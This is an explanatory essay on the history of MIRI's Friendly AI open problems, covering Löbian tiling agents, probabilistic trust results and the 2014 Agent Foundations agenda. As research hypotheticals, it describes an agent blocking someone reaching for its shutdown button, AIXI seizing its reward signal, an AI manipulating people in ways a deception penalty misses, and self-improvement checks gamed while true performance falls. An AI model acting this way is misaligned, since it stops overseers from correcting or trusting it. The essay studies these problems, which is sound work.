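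Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other, as LaVictoire and his co-authors showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other cooperates. Write $A$ for "the first program cooperates" and $B$ for "the second cooperates", so that $A\leftrightarrow\Box B$ and $B\leftrightarrow\Box A$. If there were a proof of $A\wedge B$, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. So the proof system proves $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$. By Löb's theorem it also proves $A\wedge B$, so both programs cooperate. Earlier schemes relied on checking that the two programs were identical, which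 fails if someone changes a trivial line of code. A version of the theorem for provers with limited time and memory gives the same kind of cooperation.

### Was this the right problem to work on?

Yudkowsky expected people to object that no real AI would work like the agents in the paper. He responded with an analogy to chess. A program that plays perfectly given infinite computing power is very different from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov. But anyone who can't say how to write a perfect chess program even with infinite computing power is confused about chess, and has no hope of writing a chess program that runs on a real computer. He thought stable self-modification was probably similar, though he admitted he could not be certain.

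One commenter, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Jonah, objected that there could be $10^{10}$ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on one of them was unlikely to matter. Jonah argued that one could just as well model it as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. Jonah expected the first general AI to have many interacting modules, as a human brain does, and no mathematically defined utility function. Jonah thought people would develop it by experiment, as they had with bridges, where each discovery about materials ruled out a huge number of designs.

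Yudkowsky answered that ideas carry over from one model to another, so research isn't like guessing one password out of $10^{10}$. A definite model also lets people identify its flaws, as AIXI had let him describe the anvil problem. If somebody listed five important properties that the tiling design lacked, he would consider the effort fully justified.

This is a good defence of toy problems in general, but a weaker argument that this one would carry over. Jonah's guess about how AI would develop has held up better than the paper's model of agents. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) describes current systems, built on large language models, that propose changes to their own code and prompts. These systems use test suites, reward models or automated reviewers to accept or reject the changes, without requiring proof that a change is safe.

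Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, disputed the need for logic. He suggested using martingales, a tool from statistics in which a quantity's expected value tomorrow equals its value today. Fallenstein worked out a version of the idea. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures the AI's quality, disaster strikes if the number ever reaches 0, and the number never falls on average. Then an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding disaster forever, even if every step is risky. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the aim, since it gives no method for keeping the quality from falling on average. Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful in itself. It suggests, for example, a rule under which an AI takes a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks.

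He also argued that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can decide such questions for every program. An AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of pieces and checking the moves between them. Fallenstein answered that MIRI was worried about a different problem. The toy agent can fail to approve even a trivial rewrite of itself, because the approval depends on trusting its own proof system. Fallenstein was right about what Löb's theorem implies, but Steinhardt's proposal avoids the problem if the AI can check the successor's behaviour directly. It is unclear whether a successor simple enough to check this way can also be much more capable than its parent.

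The remaining objection was about timing, as Jonah wanted to wait until it was clearer what general AI would look like. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that there might not be enough time left by then, and accepted the risk of taking the wrong approach. Christiano went further than Jonah in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an Arbital page from his blog on AI control. He argued that if an AI shares our values and estimates things as well as we do, it will also judge a proposed successor as well as we would, so people could leave the problem to it. He also thought that talk of billions of rewrites was misleading, because ten improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the AI would have made the earlier design work obsolete.

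Some readers replied that an AI specialised in mathematics and programming might start redesigning itself before it could judge the risks well. Christiano thought this unlikely, because an AI that understood why its design was effective would probably also understand why it had the right motives. His argument is strong if one already has an AI that shares our values and reasons well about itself, but much of MIRI's work was about how to build such an AI.

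### From proofs to probabilities: tiling in 2025 and 2026

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has taken up the probabilistic version of the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on it with him, he explained that researchers had begun with logic because it had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor later supplied some of the missing tools.

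Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Armstrong's observation in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They define trust as having no wish to modify another agent when given the chance, and ask when an agent trusts its own later self. Their agents use updateless decision theory. An agent using the version called UDT 1.0 responds to an observation $o$ with the action that has the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs $p$:

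$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a} E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

They prove that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, though it can be indifferent between modifying itself and not. One assumption is that a modification forcing some later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to make the modification and then making the same choice without being forced. The later self will choose whatever is best, so forcing its choice cannot improve the result. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose later, only that it will use the same rule, so the proof respects the Vingean principle.

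The assumptions are demanding. A rewrite can change only one later decision, which cannot be another rewrite. The agent also has to avoid working against itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, wipes its memory and offers them again, paying $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, and would gain from a rewrite that made it press green. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. Demski and colleagues consider this last assumption a particular weakness, and they call the results "mathematical sketches".

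A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, a rewrite can look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$. If the agent learns from experience, then under further conditions its average error shrinks to zero over time. This guarantee is weak because the agent could still occasionally make a serious mistake, and one bad rewrite might be permanent. That risk was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs in 2013.

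Demski now supervises work on trust through MATS, a research training programme. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he starts with an agent that trusts itself because that case is simpler, and hopes eventually to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI.

Moser and colleagues use the theory of computation to study self-improvement, asking whether an automatic check could accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. Suppose the current program fails a task. A replacement can run the check on itself, then fail the task if the check accepts it and succeed if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. They acknowledge that this argument is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result about undecidability. Steinhardt's objection therefore applies to it more directly than to the Löbian obstacle. A check that runs a finite list of candidates for a limited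 time can be perfectly reliable about the score it measures. But they construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the program's true performance gets worse.

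## Why did the series stop, and what did the 2014 agenda take over?

The series probably stopped because explaining each problem took more of Yudkowsky's time than MIRI could spare. Nobody at MIRI seems to have announced that it was over or given a reason. In December 2014 two recently hired researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, published a technical agenda that covered most of the same problems.

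### Where the time went

The first documented delay came from launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation that teaches reasoning skills. In mid-2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much into the launch. But he already knew this when he promised the sequence for late August, so the launch explains the late start better than the missed deadline.

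According to the strategy MIRI published in April 2013, Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on the economics of self-improvement, the subject of OPFAI #1. MIRI also decided to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI and leave more of the public outreach to groups at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match. By then it was less committed to the series, saying only that, beyond the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky "may write explanations of some other open problems".

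The new strategy relied on workshops. Four researchers produced the main result of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* in one week in November 2012, and MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, with 35 researchers in all. At the first of these, 12 people spent up to three weeks trying as many open problems as they could, to find out which were tractable. The last two led to seven technical reports. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems, so MIRI was now explaining them in person to people it might hire. That probably made a written series for LessWrong less urgent, though MIRI did not give this as a reason.

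The tiling paper took about two months of researchers' time. At the end of 2013 MIRI had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, alongside four operations staff. If there were two dozen problems and each took two months, describing them all would have taken him four years.

MIRI explicitly linked this burden to a change in how the series was written. Yudkowsky would put his rough thoughts on a problem into a Facebook group, and Bensinger and several others would turn them into LessWrong posts. They tried this first on naturalized induction. In early 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky still had other problems in his queue. Muehlhauser hoped to hire more people who could explain them.

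The new process seems to have produced only Bensinger's five posts. It saved Yudkowsky's time, but it needed writers who could follow the research, and they were hard to find. Technical writing was still one of MIRI's main bottlenecks in 2016, according to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*.

### The doubts of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible". More than a year after the series' first deadline, he had evidently not given up on it.

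The group disagreed about how developed a problem had to be before outsiders could work on it. Amodei thought a plain English description and a good argument for caring about the problem would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve 50% or even 80% of a problem first. In MIRI (2014), an agreed summary of the disagreements, Steinhardt sides with Amodei, though he had conceded in the meeting that Yudkowsky's approach would attract more people because it amounted to offering them an easy paper. By Yudkowsky's standard, a month was too short for the whole series.

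Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle mainly because it was crisp enough for other people to work on. He thought the eventual theory of AI might never run into it. Steinhardt, who had only skimmed the tiling paper, had heard him call it "not a big obstacle" several times and had taken this to mean a small obstacle that researchers would still have to overcome. Steinhardt took AI risk seriously and knew the people at MIRI, so if he had misunderstood the paper's purpose, other academics were likely to as well.

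Yudkowsky was more interested in how an AI, even with unlimited computing power, could acquire a utility function it did not yet know. He had many variations on this problem, but none as crisp as the Löbian obstacle. In one, the AI had to learn what a species values from its brains without gaining any reason to rewrite those brains.

They then tried to formulate another problem on the spot. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed adding a rule to any algorithm that it must stop soon after a certain input becomes 1. Yudkowsky objected that this constrained the machine and not the mind running on it, so an AI that wanted to build the highest possible stack of red blocks would have a reason to build itself a new machine without the rule. Steinhardt next suggested an agent that builds the highest stack it can while always obeying the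 button. Steinhardt agreed that this agent would still put a hand in the way if it saw you reaching for the button. They ended up understanding the difficulty better but had no mathematical problem to give anyone, and Steinhardt thought researchers would have to solve several other problems first.

The visitors also questioned the strategy behind the series. Karnofsky expected many of the hardest problems to be easier to solve later, with the help of advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then, and that tools able to help that much might not be safe.

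Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could make an AI robust. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions that produced it. He imagined an AI that wants smiles and at first gets them by making people happy. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Amodei found it strange that an AI could model people so well and have such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have been wrong about which one it wanted. An AI can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal. This argument shows that a capable AI could have such a goal, but not that it is likely to.

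Karnofsky wanted MIRI to persuade mainstream AI researchers that the danger was real. He believed the main thing academics lacked was the habit of choosing problems by their importance, while Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too. The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, because engaging academics was already much of his job. In a January follow-up that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told him that the larger difficulties were differences in culture and communication. Steinhardt would have begun with software errors in increasingly common autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but not everyone liked the framing.

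### The six topics of the 2014 agenda

In April 2014, MIRI hired Soares and Fallenstein, who had both attended its workshops, giving it people who could do both the research and the writing. In June, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for MIRI to do less outreach and invest more in the technical agenda. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) explains that it held only one workshop that year, partly to give its researchers time to write up existing results.

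The result was a paper by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They called an AI "aligned" if it is smarter than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few researchers were studying, that mattered especially for alignment, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, for example, because many were already working on it.

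**Realistic world-models.** This topic begins with naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein broke it into three questions: which possible worlds contain the agent, how to favour the simpler ones, and how to score the agent's performance. An existing score, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, rates an agent $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ runs over computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. An agent could score well by seizing control of its rewards, as AIXI would. Scoring the state of the world instead leads to the "ontology identification" problem. Suppose programmers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but the AI's best model of the world is a program that computes quantum physics. The AI then needs a way to find the diamonds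 in that program.

**Decision theory.** An agent has to compare what would happen under each available action, but a deterministic agent will take only one of them, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. An agent that reasons only about physical causes treats its copy's choice as fixed, defects, and gets 1. But the copy always makes the same choice, so the agent would have gotten 2 by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that also covers less exact copies, such as one written in a different programming language or one that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

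**Logical uncertainty.** You may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which of its two exits a ball dropped into it will come out of, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. A natural alternative is to assign probabilities to complete, consistent sets of logical sentences, but a limited reasoner cannot check that a set is consistent. It could provisionally use any set that looks consistent and drop it when a contradiction appears. It would also need initial probabilities. Hutter and colleagues had defined some with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate them.

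**Vingean reflection** is reasoning about a successor too capable to predict in detail, and it includes the Löbian obstacle. Existing methods might verify that a military drone follows its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would think of strategies nobody had anticipated. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that a practical AI would not reason about its successors by pure logic. They defended the logical models by pointing out that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics.

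**Error-tolerant design.** Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction because it reasons as if it might be dangerously flawed. Penalising deception would not be enough, because the agent could look for ways to manipulate people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had struggled to formulate the "shutdown problem", for which Stuart Armstrong proposed a partial solution called utility indifference. If an agent expects 100 points from continuing its work and 10 from shutting down, its designers add 90 points to the shutdown outcome. The agent then gains nothing by pressing its shutdown button or by preventing someone else from pressing it, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. A related problem, "domesticity", is how to give an AI a reason to have little effect on the world.

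**Value specification.** Programmers cannot write down everything people care about, so the AI has to learn it. If they label scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may favour mechanical dolls that look happy. A system should notice what its examples leave open and ask about it, checking whether the figures have to be real people before checking whether there should be a breeze. The agenda also covers how to infer people's preferences from a model of how they decide, and what to do when people themselves are uncertain about ethics.

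### Did the agenda replace the series?

MIRI does not seem to have presented the agenda as a replacement for the series. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI's announcement of 23 December 2014, does not mention the series. The case for calling the agenda a replacement rests on the timing and on how many of the problems match.

| Earlier problem | Place in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|
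| Non-Cartesian Solomonoff induction, or naturalized induction | Realistic world-models |
| Second-order logical Solomonoff induction | No heading |
| Utility functions from realistic models of human decisions | Value specification |
| Value extrapolation | Value specification, partly as a philosophical problem |
| Microeconomics of self-improvement (OPFAI #1) | No heading |
| Decision algorithms for Newcomb's problem | Decision theory |
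| Robust cooperation | Decision theory |
| Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle (OPFAI #2) | Vingean reflection |

Logical uncertainty was missing from the 2012 list, though Yudkowsky had included it in his 2011 talk. The 2014 agenda's largest addition was error-tolerant design, but Muehlhauser's 2013 review had already mentioned the problem of keeping an AI from acting with full autonomy before people have made it trustworthy. Ontology identification was also new, although Peter de Blanc had written about a similar problem for the institute in 2011.

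In the 2014 agenda, the speed of self-improvement appears only in a footnote about I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. This fits Muehlhauser's view that OPFAI #1 was strategy research, since knowing how fast an AI will improve does not tell anyone how to design it.

The overview paper was close in form to the academic document that Muehlhauser had planned in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, but the LessWrong sequence that was supposed to come first was never completed. It has 11 pages of text, and six supporting papers go into more detail. It was aimed at newcomers with a technical background, whereas the sequence would have started with LessWrong readers. Yudkowsky, the only planned author of the sequence, did not write the overview. MIRI's web page *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which collects the papers, lists him as a co-author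 only of "Corrigibility".

Soares and Fallenstein also wrote up their problems without first solving half of each one. They labelled 14 problems "technical" and one "philosophical", but several of the 14 are questions in ordinary English with references to further reading. This approach is closer to what Amodei had recommended than to Yudkowsky's standard, and it probably helped them finish.

Readers on LessWrong disputed whether these were the right problems. Soares defended them with a historical version of Yudkowsky's chess analogy. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. Claude Shannon later showed how a machine could search a tree of possible moves, and practical programs built on that idea. One reader replied that the human mind is intelligent without a theory of naturalized induction or counterfactuals,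 and might be a collection of learned tricks with no ideal method behind them. Soares agreed that people might build a general AI by adding more such tricks, but expected that AI to be much harder to align.

Soares and Fallenstein had already allowed for the reader's objection, which is a good one if the question is how to build a capable AI. They warned that people might create a superintelligence without understanding the methods they used, and wanted the theory to exist before that happened.

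### After 2014

The agenda's clearest success was in logical uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published "Logical Induction", which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if traders could profit from a pattern in the digits of $\pi$, the prices would eventually reflect it. If they could find no pattern, the probability of each digit would settle near 10%, even at positions too distant to calculate in time. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Soares considered it serious progress on two or perhaps three of the agenda's big problems.

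In the same year, MIRI began dividing its research time between the 2014 agenda and a second agenda on machine learning. Taylor (2016) asked how to train a system to do something like finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". MIRI then gave the 2014 paper its "Agent Foundations" title to distinguish the two agendas.

In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", a LessWrong sequence on much the same problems, with hand-drawn illustrations and little mathematics. They organised it around the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Its four topics were decision theory, world-models, "robust delegation", which includes trusting a successor and learning human values, and "subsystem alignment", which is about preventing parts of an agent from working against the whole. In January 2021 MIRI still listed "Embedded Agency" and "Logical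 Induction" among the recent papers on its home page.

Outsiders continued to have trouble with the argument for this research. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, found the research appealing as basic science, since nobody had a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. They then spent more than 100 hours, partly in conversation with MIRI, trying to write a more detailed case for it, but did not think their versions captured MIRI's views very well.

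MIRI turned towards policy and public communication in 2024. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, but wondered how well staff hired for their technical knowledge would adapt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they called for an international halt to developing superintelligence.
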